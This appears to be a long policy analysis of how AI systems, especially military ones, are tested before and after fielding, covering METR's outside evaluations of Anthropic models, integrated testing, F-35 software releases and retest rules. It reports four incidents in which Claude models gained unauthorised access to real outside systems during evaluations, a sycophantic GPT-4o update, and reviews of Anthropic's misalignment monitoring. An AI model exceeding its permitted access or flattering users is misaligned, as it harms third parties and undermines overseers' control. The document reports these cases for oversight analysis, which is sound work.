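In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. If so, companies' cooperation may be less voluntary than the order implies.

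Thirty days is enough for thousands of automated runs but would be very short for an operational test, which needs a unit, its equipment, a range and people to play the enemy. The testers would have to book all of these before they knew what the model could do.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published the terms of much of its work with Anthropic. Those terms show how much an outsider's findings depend on access.

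In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It accessed the model through an API, an interface that lets programmers send requests to a model. Mythos 5 did so well that METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded, based partly on a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

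For Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. The work was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR was much more critical in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intended. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report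 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. So an evaluator can publish serious criticism even when the company could have stopped it. The review is weaker evidence about the models, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

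The terms for independent evaluators were already changing by 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

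In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions. Congress is better placed when the system under test is a weapon, because it gets the same report as the Secretary.

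Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank cannot send them away if it dislikes their findings.

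The October terms remove the veto, which answers part of this criticism. Money also looks like a smaller problem than Gyges's other points. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and Anthropic has said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. The personal ties remain, and METR still relies on Anthropic's consent, whereas no contractor can remove the Pentagon's Director.

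### Whether developers know best

Developers can object that their own testers know far more than any outsider. In-house testers know what changed in each update and how the model was trained, and they can examine versions that nobody else has seen. METR's experience partly supports this. Its own tests in June could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities, and in September most of its evidence came from the company. But access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

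Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the open internet.

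The search for these incidents also shows that a company can miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the scan had missed a whole set, and in August it found a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic discovered the gap because it was preparing to show its records to an outside group, which did not require METR's researchers to know more than Anthropic's engineers.

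In-house testers' greater knowledge does not remove the incentives that Senator Roth described in 1983. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' unease. Colleagues who want to ship can overrule in-house testers even when the testers are right. The best arrangement is probably for developers to share what they know while outsiders control the test design, the secret cases and the report. The law on operational testing already limits weapons contractors' role in a similar way.

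### Updates after release

None of these arrangements for commercial models requires a company to hold back an update until an outsider has tested it. METR's summaries in June and September each covered one version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but assessed the models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. METR had assessed Mythos 5.1 before this review appeared. For a military system with monthly updates, a review on this schedule would arrive three or four versions late.

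An evaluator can instead assess everything a company uses over a set period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. This avoids tying the verdict to one product name, but the verdict still goes out of date as the companies adopt new models.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 applied to future models within a specified scope. A military test agency could similarly approve a range of updates in advance. It would need to define that range by measured results on its own independent test set, because the amount of retraining is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. If the developer defined the range, it would in effect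 be deciding when its own product needed a new test.

Outside reviewers can also promise to revise their conclusions. In May 2026, METR published the original and an updated version of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to change the report and promised to publish another review if the changes materially affected its opinions. A military tester could make the same commitment about a fielded system, but would have to learn of each change in time to act on it.

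The American government's arrangements only partly provide for testing AI systems that change after fielding. The 2024 agreements provide for access after release, which allows the government to test an update but does not ensure that it will. The June 2026 order concerns access before release, so its coverage of updates depends largely on whether a retrained model or a new system prompt counts as a release. The public cannot easily find out, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

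Embedded evaluators are in the best position to follow updates because they can see changes while engineers are still working on them. Six people could not test everything a large AI company changes, but they could find out which changes need testing.

The Department of Defense requires in its manual that operational testing keep pace with the model's development and continue after fielding, with criteria for when to test again. Testers therefore need every new version of the model, and the developer's record of what changed, for as long as the system is in service. If the contract gives them the weights only for the initial operational test, units will be using a different version after the first update.

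## Running developmental and operational testing together

Operational testers have traditionally waited for developers to hand over a finished system. If the developers of a drone's image recogniser retrain it every month, testers who wait will often judge a version that units no longer use. Integrated testing brings operational testers in during development and lets them share data with developmental testers. Pentagon policy already encourages integrated testing, and several recent proposals would continue it for as long as an AI system is in service.

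### How integrated testing works

GAO describes integrated testing as collaboration in which developmental and operational testers share plans and data so that each test builds on earlier ones. For the recogniser, it would start with a joint team. Pentagon policy directs programmes to set one up early but does not specify how early. The operational testers on the team describe the conditions the drone will face and what a unit needs from it. If they want to know how often jamming makes the recogniser lose a vehicle, they can ask for a suitable recorder before the engineers settle the design.

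The team then looks for flights that can serve both groups. Suppose the engineers need 40 flights to check the camera and model, and the operational testers need 30 with an ordinary crew. If 20 flights have an ordinary crew, realistic targets and the engineers' instruments, the programme can fly 50 times instead of 70.

Both groups see the results quickly. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share findings until the report was signed, which delayed repairs. In integrated testing, engineers could learn on Tuesday that the recogniser had missed white lorries on Monday, then retrain it before the team flies again. Only the independent test set is not shared.

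Part of the test cycle can be very short. In Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, one developer built a system that cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. The system tested each model on data withheld from the companies that supplied the models, according to the National Academies' study of Air Force practice, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). But such tools measured only a model's accuracy in isolation, and watching a crew use the model on a mission still takes as long as before.

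At the end of integrated testing, the operational testers take one frozen version of the system, fly missions of their own design and write their own report. The law still requires an initial operational test before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production, but integrated testing can make that test smaller if testers have already answered some of the questions in earlier flights.

Two Army programmes described in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon test office, use parts of this approach. Since fiscal 2024 an ordinary aviation unit has flown the upgraded CH-47F Chinook helicopter in a series of demonstrations. These are not official operational tests, and DOT&E did not approve plans for them. But its staff and the Army's testers collected data, which DOT&E will use in a report after a larger demonstration planned for early 2027. The Army's integrated air and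 missile defence system, whose software changes often, gets a new annex to its test strategy every year.

### Retraining between tests

Shared data are less useful when the model changes between flights, because testers have to discount the earlier results after each retraining. Suppose the recogniser completes five test events of 12 flights each without a failure, and the developers retrain it after each of the first four. If the testers halve the weight of all earlier flights at each retraining, the 60 flights count as about 23. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 12 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if one version had flown all 60. Testers can discount earlier results much less for a helicopter that hardly changes between demonstrations.

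Retraining also disrupts the sequence of developmental testing followed by operational testing, because the recogniser may need both every month. The National Academies found no clear line between developmental and operational testing of AI, or between the initial operational test and later ones. The two kinds of test still measure different things. A retrained model could label more photographs correctly and still fail in its mission, just as the Sergeant York failed despite meeting most of its specifications.

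Most current models do not learn by themselves in the field, the National Academies noted, so testers can still examine each retrained model before a unit receives it. For systems critical to a mission or to safety, its committee agreed with the Pentagon test office that every substantive update needs an operational test before fielding. It called this a "mini-OT" and expected later updates to need less testing in most cases.

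The committee would allow testers to run this small test in a digital twin, a computer model that engineers update with data from the real system. That would make frequent tests affordable, but Congress does not count an assessment based only on simulation as operational testing. A simulated crew also cannot show whether real soldiers have stopped checking the recogniser's answers. Testers would still need some flights with real crews.

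### GAO's study of December 2025

GAO examined whether Pentagon policy supports this way of working. From its earlier research on how leading companies develop products, it took four practices and applied them to weapons testing:

- Programmes involve testers early, including in the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for developing and buying the weapon.
- Testers work in repeated cycles that combine developmental and operational testing.
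- Testers have access to digital twins and to "digital threads", shared sources of current data about the product.
- Users give feedback throughout, under a written agreement that sets out how.

GAO compared these practices with the binding policies of the Pentagon and the three military departments, leaving out guidance because officials are generally free to ignore it. It also visited one test organisation in each department and read the plans of eight programmes, including the F-35 fighter, the T-7A training aircraft and the Ford-class aircraft carrier.

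The policies for buying software and for meeting urgent needs contained some of the practices, but those for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The larger of these two routes covers 79 programmes with about $2.3 trillion of planned investment. The Pentagon may therefore test an AI model repeatedly if it buys the model as software, but not if it buys the same model as part of a new aircraft.

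Officials in nearly half of the eight programmes said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy. This can cause delays later, because what testers may see depends on the contract. Air Force testers said getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said some programmes put off talking to them while working through technical problems.

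GAO made 13 recommendations. Twelve of them put the same three requests to four recipients, who answered as follows:

| Request | Pentagon's two test offices | Air Force | Army | Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let testers contribute to acquisition strategies | Partly agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Partly agreed |
| Require repeated, integrated testing with digital twins and threads | Partly agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Partly agreed |
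| Require agreements on user feedback | Partly agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Refused |

The thirteenth recommendation was for the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to require programmes to get testers' advice on their acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed. It had argued that its test policies could not impose such a rule, so the first request depends on this one.

Some of the agreement may not lead to much change. The Air Force accepted all three requests but said its existing policy already met much of the first two, which GAO disputed. The Navy wanted to wait for new Pentagon acquisition policy before changing its own.

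The Navy refused the third request, pointing out that its policy already tells programmes to work with fleet operators and operational testers to identify the tasks, measures and conditions for a test. GAO replied that this was not the same as a process for collecting users' views throughout testing. GAO's argument is stronger for AI, because sailors who help plan a test in January cannot say then how the March version will change their work. A feedback agreement would give them a regular way to report those changes.

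The study is better evidence about the Pentagon's rules than about the value of the four practices. Its eight programmes do not represent all weapons, and GAO did not compare the results of programmes that followed the practices with those of programmes that did not. GAO did not provide the estimate of costs and savings that the Pentagon asked for, or examine whether testers who help to write an acquisition strategy find it harder to criticise the weapon afterwards.

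### Four proposals for continuous testing

Four other bodies have proposed starting testing earlier and continuing it after fielding. They differ over who should work alongside the developers and what testers should contribute.

A National Academies committee went furthest, concluding in 2023 that AI needs "radically deeper" technical integration among designers, testers and users. It cited a combined test force at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida as a useful model. Command of the force alternates between the developmental and operational sides, and the commander can direct resources from both. The committee also wanted one senior official in charge of AI testing across the department.

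The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary, studied all weapons at the request of Congress. Its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) called for testing to continue into training and operations, because people learn a great deal about a system after its official tests end. This would help with AI, since each exercise could show how the current version performs. But a commander runs an exercise to train a unit and is unlikely to repeat a situation 30 times to give testers a larger sample.

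The Department of Defense wrote its February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers only. It wants them to measure how early models behave, then use the results to advise on the design and the "concept of employment", the plan for how units will use the system. If the recogniser does badly at dusk, testers might ask the engineers for a better model and suggest that units use the system only by day. The guidebook belongs to a wider plan to replace separate test events with a continuous "campaign of learning". GAO reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon had not put this plan into policy or adopted it across the department.

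The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends placing operators with the developers early in a programme. Testers would talk regularly with the programme office and operators, and together they would revise the measures of performance. Such revisions make sense because, as Josh Wallin notes in CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a model's technical scores may not match its performance on a mission. He also wants contracts to require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook any.

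Testers stay more independent if operators, rather than the testers themselves, work alongside the developers. But an operator who has spent a year with the engineers is no longer a typical user, so the final test needs a different crew. Revising the measures is also risky, because a programme could drop a measure that its system is failing. The operational test agency could prevent this by fixing the measures for each version before that version's final test begins.

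### The F-35's software releases

The F-35 is a useful precedent because its programme keeps adding functions to aircraft already in service. *F-35 Lightning II*, in DOT&E's fiscal 2025 annual report, compares the last three software releases for aircraft that have the older type of onboard computer.

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
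| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not yet released |
| Trial versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Trial versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| Time from first developmental flight to release | 13 months | 13 months | More than 45 months |
| All planned functions included | Yes | No | No |

The programme planned these releases 10 to 13 months apart, which is slow by the standards of commercial AI. It still released only one of the three on time, and that one lacked some planned functions.

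Operational testers did not wait for finished software. They first flew each release two to nine months after the first developmental flight. Their team, which includes British and Australian testers, uses four kinds of test:

- Capability test events check new functions and repairs, often on early software.
- Mission area trials take place during large joint exercises and may also use early software.
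- Dedicated operational missions judge the aircraft's performance in combat scenarios, generally with the final software.
- Weapons events involve carrying or firing weapons.

According to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 entry, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the team may run the first two kinds of test without the Pentagon test office's approval, but needs it for dedicated missions and weapons events. This keeps a separate operational test without requiring all developmental testing to finish first. A programme with a retrained model could divide approval the same way.

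Software problems limited and then interrupted testing of Release 30R08. In February 2023, the office approved only four weapons events because the final software and some test equipment were missing. That October, it approved eight dedicated missions and seven more weapons events. The team had completed four of the missions by February 2024, when it ordered testing to stop because the software was unstable and had two faults in the most severe category. It allowed limited testing to resume in October 2024.

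For most of fiscal 2025, the operational testers worked mainly for the developers, flying interim versions and reporting faults to the contractor's software team. They did so partly because the programme had converted most of its developmental test aircraft to the new computers. During the year they wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the Pentagon test office took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

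Dedicated operational testing of 30R08 started again in September 2025, during a large exercise. The testers had noticed that the latest version was more stable, but the office still could not say whether the release was effective in combat. The programme had fielded no new combat capability that year.

Aircraft with the new computers, known as Technology Refresh 3, were in a worse position. Their software did not yet support everything the older aircraft could do, so the programme switched off some combat functions and the services began accepting the aircraft for training in July 2024. Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 of them by the end of September 2025, but none of those delivered to the American services was ready for combat. Nobody had completed a dedicated operational test of one, and the programme itself had judged the first two software releases unsuitable for such a test.

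The Pentagon had meanwhile approved full-rate production in March 2024, as the law allowed, after receiving the report on the initial operational test. The main part of that report assessed an older configuration, Block 3F, and a separate annex covered tests of later upgrades.

Simulation has not kept up either. Operational testers fly some missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a large simulator with a digital twin, or software copy, of the F-35. The programme began integrating the twin that matches software release 30R08 in August 2024 and did not expect it to be accredited for operational testing until early fiscal 2027, more than three years after the release's original due date. A digital twin saves time only if somebody updates and checks it as often as the real system changes.

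New hardware, tight funding and a shortage of properly equipped test aircraft also contributed to the F-35's delays, so the delays do not show that yearly releases are in themselves too frequent. A retrained recogniser might not need new hardware, but its programme would still need enough aircraft and crews for each release. Engineers would also find it harder to trace why a function had stopped working.

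### Whether testers can judge a system they helped to shape

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, now supports much closer integration of contractor, developmental and operational testing, in line with the Secretary's November 2025 acquisition strategy. Its report says that testers must "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the barriers between the three. The office plans to use data from all of them in its evaluations, and says it has kept its objectivity and independence.

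Involving testers early has several benefits. Developers can fix a fault more cheaply before they have built other parts around it. Testers who take part early understand the system better, so they can choose harder cases, and they can report their results before further updates make those results outdated.

But advice can give a tester a stake in the result. Suppose an operational tester suggests that the recogniser should show a confidence score next to each label, and the developers add one. Six months later, the same tester has to judge whether the scores mislead crews. Even an honest tester may be slow to see the harm in their own idea. A tester who works with the engineers every day can also easily give away what the final test contains.

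One option is to have developmental and operational testers collect data together but leave the evaluation to people who did not help with the design. The F-35 offers some support for this. Its operational testers spent most of a year assisting the developers, but the Pentagon test office still said those flights were inadequate for judging the aircraft's performance in combat. This was a fairly easy case, though, because the software was plainly unstable. It does not show what the office would do with a release that looked good on shared data and had a powerful sponsor waiting for it.

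Separate evaluators also depend on what other people record. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. According to DOT&E, the maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have often failed to report them. The official reliability figures therefore understate the problem, and even an evaluator with no connection to the programme would get the same figures from the same database.

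The choice of test conditions also matters, because if the joint team never flew in snow, its data can't show an evaluator how the system performs in snow. Separating data collection from evaluation therefore works only if the evaluators can specify in advance what the team must record and can order their own tests.

An operational test agency could divide its staff accordingly. Some testers would work with the developers throughout and share their findings. Others would set the recording requirements at the start, give no advice on the design, and keep the independent test set. This second group would also run the final missions on the frozen version with a new crew. A commander who had directed the joint work, as at Eglin, would have no part in the verdict. This would take more people than a single mixed team, but it would let developers learn from testers without having testers judge their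 own suggestions.

The final test would also need protection from cuts. Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that competition with China could lead the armed forces to field AI too fast and test it too little, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. A programme under that pressure could cite hundreds of shared flights and ask to skip the last 20. Earlier flights may justify a smaller test for the Chinook, because the helicopter changes little between demonstrations, but if a recogniser has been retrained, the last 20 flights may be the only ones by the version that soldiers will use.

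## Rules for when a changed system must be tested again

Even if the recogniser passes its final flights, the developers may deliver a new version a month later. A retest trigger is a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether to test again and how much. It can be based on a kind of change, such as a new camera, or on a measured result, such as a fall in accuracy of more than two points. The National Academies wanted an operational test for every substantive update to a critical system, but that leaves open which updates are substantive.

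### The trouble with approving one version

Regulators of medical software face the same problem. Requiring a new approval for every change to the approved version delays improvements, but if the maker can change the software freely, nobody outside the company examines what patients get.

Both mistakes can leave a unit with thousands of extra wrong labels. Suppose a new operational test of the recogniser takes six months, and the new version would cut errors from 12 to 8 in every 100 labels. A unit that asks for 1,000 labels a day would get 40 extra wrong ones a day while it waited, or about 7,200 in all. If the unit skipped the test and the new version was worse by the same amount, it would also get about 7,200 extra wrong labels in six months, without knowing.

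In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Science, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues called this the "update problem". They argued that locking an algorithm against changes does not make it safe, because the patients and data it is used on keep changing. They wanted regulators to focus less on whether software is locked and more on continuously monitoring its risks. In *The Need for a System View to Regulate Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Software as Medical Device* (2020), the same group added that regulators should also consider the people who use the software.

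The argument is sound but incomplete, because monitoring finds a fault only after the software starts making mistakes, and only if somebody learns the right answers. A hospital may learn them from a biopsy, but a unit that fires at a vehicle 20 kilometres away may never find out what the vehicle was, so it has a greater need for testing before the software is released. Freezing the model also makes faults easier to trace. If a frozen recogniser gets worse, the cause must be in its surroundings, but if the model and the weather changed in the same week, either could be the cause.

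### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets detailed rules for retesting weapons after they change. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The testing rules apply regardless of how the department buys the weapon or whether the Pentagon test office oversees it.

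The directive does not cover unarmed drones or cyber weapons, so it would apply to the recogniser on a drone that carries missiles but not on one that carries only a camera. It probably also excludes software that ranks targets at a headquarters, unless the department treats that software as part of a weapon.

After the initial operational test, any further change must go through "appropriate" testing, as the Pentagon test office directs, to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers are supposed to use automated tools where feasible and look for new "operating states".

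A drone might have four such states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A table called the state transition matrix describes how the drone can switch between them. If engineers add a state in which the drone circles and waits for other drones, the Pentagon test office can order tests of how it behaves while waiting. If they let it go straight from searching to attacking, the office may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

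This works for ordinary software, because engineers write the states and the moves between them, but it works badly for a learned model. Suppose the old recogniser mistook 2 per cent of ambulances for armoured carriers, and the retrained one mistakes 6 per cent. The drone now tracks ambulances three times as often, but its four states and permitted moves are the same. Retraining leaves the matrix unchanged if it shows only which moves are possible, but almost always changes it if it gives the probability of each move. The department defines the matrix by a system's "ability" to move between states, which better fits a matrix of possible moves.

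The rule is also mainly about safety, so a new version that hit no friendly vehicles but missed half the enemy's could satisfy it. The directive separately requires the services to do realistic operational testing of changes, but does not specify how much.

Some changes also require new approval from senior officials. Three officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon and fall outside the scope of the approval. A new theatre or enemy tactic can therefore trigger a review even if the model stays the same.

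How often a system needs another review depends on how officials word the first approval. If they approve a drone for attacking tracked vehicles in northern Europe, they must review it again before a unit uses it in a desert. An approval for attacking "ground vehicles" would probably allow its use in a desert or against a new type of lorry without another review.

A working group that includes the Pentagon test office advises on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a military department or another part of the Pentagon asks. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

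The department also requires testers to show, before these weapons are fielded, that developers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick correction is sensible in a war, but each correction is another change to test, and the department has set no minimum for how thorough that test must be.

The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell how well these rules work, or whether a weapon has ever gone back for approval because its model was retrained.

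### The triggers in Manual 5000.101

Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon test office's manual for AI, covers many kinds of armed and unarmed systems. It requires the programme manager to plan for the period after fielding and to write into that plan the criteria that will trigger new operational tests, new live-fire tests and performance reports.

The programme's test strategy must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. It must list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Testers must help assess the effects of both deliberate updates and drift.

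The manual sets no thresholds and lists no changes that always require a test. A manager could write "retest after any major change" and put off defining "major" until later, when the programme may be short of time and money.

For programmes on its oversight list, the Pentagon test office reviews the test strategy and could reject a weak monitoring plan. But the triggers for retesting belong to the manager's plan for sustaining the system, and the manual does not clearly require the office to approve that plan. The office could therefore approve how a programme detects changes without approving its rules for responding to them.

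The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "other advanced types of AI". Developers now use reinforcement learning to train most leading language models, so the manual excludes those models on two grounds. Testers must still plan for "hallucinations", which the manual defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content, even though these are mainly a fault of generative AI.

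Because of the exclusion, the manual does not require managers to write retest triggers for a language model that ranks targets, even though such models probably change more often than any other kind of AI the armed forces use. The exclusion does not exempt language models from operational testing under the law or the department's general policy.

In its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), Britain's Ministry of Defence treats assurance as work that continues throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of defence. But Britain has no counterpart to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. The decision to retest a changed system is therefore more likely to stay with people responsible for both its progress and its safety.

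### Revisions ordered in 2026

Both American texts are due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop reported that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the updated directive was due in early September. The Pentagon must then bring its other AI policies into line, which should include Manual 5000.101.

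In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. Tan (2026), drawing on The Washington Post, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the government had not published a new version by late September.

The new version may be weaker. Tan also cites the Post's report that, at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that month, American and Russian diplomats pushed to remove several safeguards from the draft text, including a requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble the deleted safeguards. Still, a government may reject a rule in a treaty and keep a similar one for its own forces.

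The memorandum could help testers learn about changes that should trigger a retest. The White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would require vendors to report at least some changes.

However, an official can approve a change without testing it, and the memorandum does not define "materially". A vendor could honestly think a change was too small to report even if it did harm, as Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep responses short did. A contract would be safer if it required vendors to report every change to the model, prompt, settings and serving software, and let the testers judge which ones matter.

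The White House also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security systems, including methods for sustaining them after fielding. Officials had to submit the methods for review within 120 days, by early October, but some may remain classified. The same memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", so testers may face more new versions and have less time for each.

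### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve an AI device along with its maker's plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve these plans.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it made final in December 2024, describes three parts of a plan:

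- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes the results a new version has to achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If a new version does not achieve the required results, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs the agency's ordinary review.

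A plan for the recogniser might allow the developers to retrain it every month on newly labelled photographs from the same type of camera. The operational test agency would run each version on its independent test set. It would accept a version that scored no more than one point below the first approved version overall, and no more than three points below it on any group of vehicles. A new camera, a new type of target or a move to another region would require flights with a crew.

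In medicine, the maker normally runs the tests in the plan and decides whether the new version has passed. The FDA reviews the method beforehand but does not examine each update before release. A military programme could use the same kind of plan but have the test agency check each update, which would preserve more independence.

Only a small minority of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised have such a plan, perhaps partly because makers have to know in some detail what they will change. That is feasible for a recogniser that is trained on more photographs every month. It is much harder for a language model that the vendor may replace with a different design next year, and impossible for a customer who has been told nothing about the replacement.

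The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a similar rule for civil systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some used in medicine, policing and employment. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. A provider must assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

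The Act's rule is somewhat circular because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so a provider may have to test a retrained model to find out whether it needs a new assessment. In practice, the provider would probably run a quick regression test after every change, and a full assessment if the results were bad. The same sequence would suit a military tester, as long as the quick test measured more than just average accuracy.

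Little is known yet about how the European rule works in practice. Lawmakers originally set it to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in products that other European laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028.

### Aircraft and systems that keep learning

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about systems that change by themselves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which changes in use, as separate problems for safety assurance.

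A developer can retrain an aircraft's model on the ground and seek approval for the result, but no established method exists for certifying a model that adjusts its own parameters in flight. Military testers could reasonably take the same position, although a unit would adapt more slowly if it had to wait for developers to retrain its model.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when regulators concentrate on individual changes. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as a modification of that family. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not understand how much MCAS had changed. In 2018 and 2019, two MAX planes crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people.

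A panel of international regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), recommended that authorities evaluate each change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, did not learn, so the case provides little evidence about machine learning. But it shows that reviewing only what has changed can miss the combined effect of the changes, even when the regulator has far more legal power than most.

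### Ten small losses

A rule that judges every update against the version before it can let a system get steadily worse. Suppose the recogniser starts at 90 per cent accuracy, and testers accept any update that is no more than one point worse than the last. Ten updates could each pass and leave it at

90 − (10 × 1) = 80 per cent.

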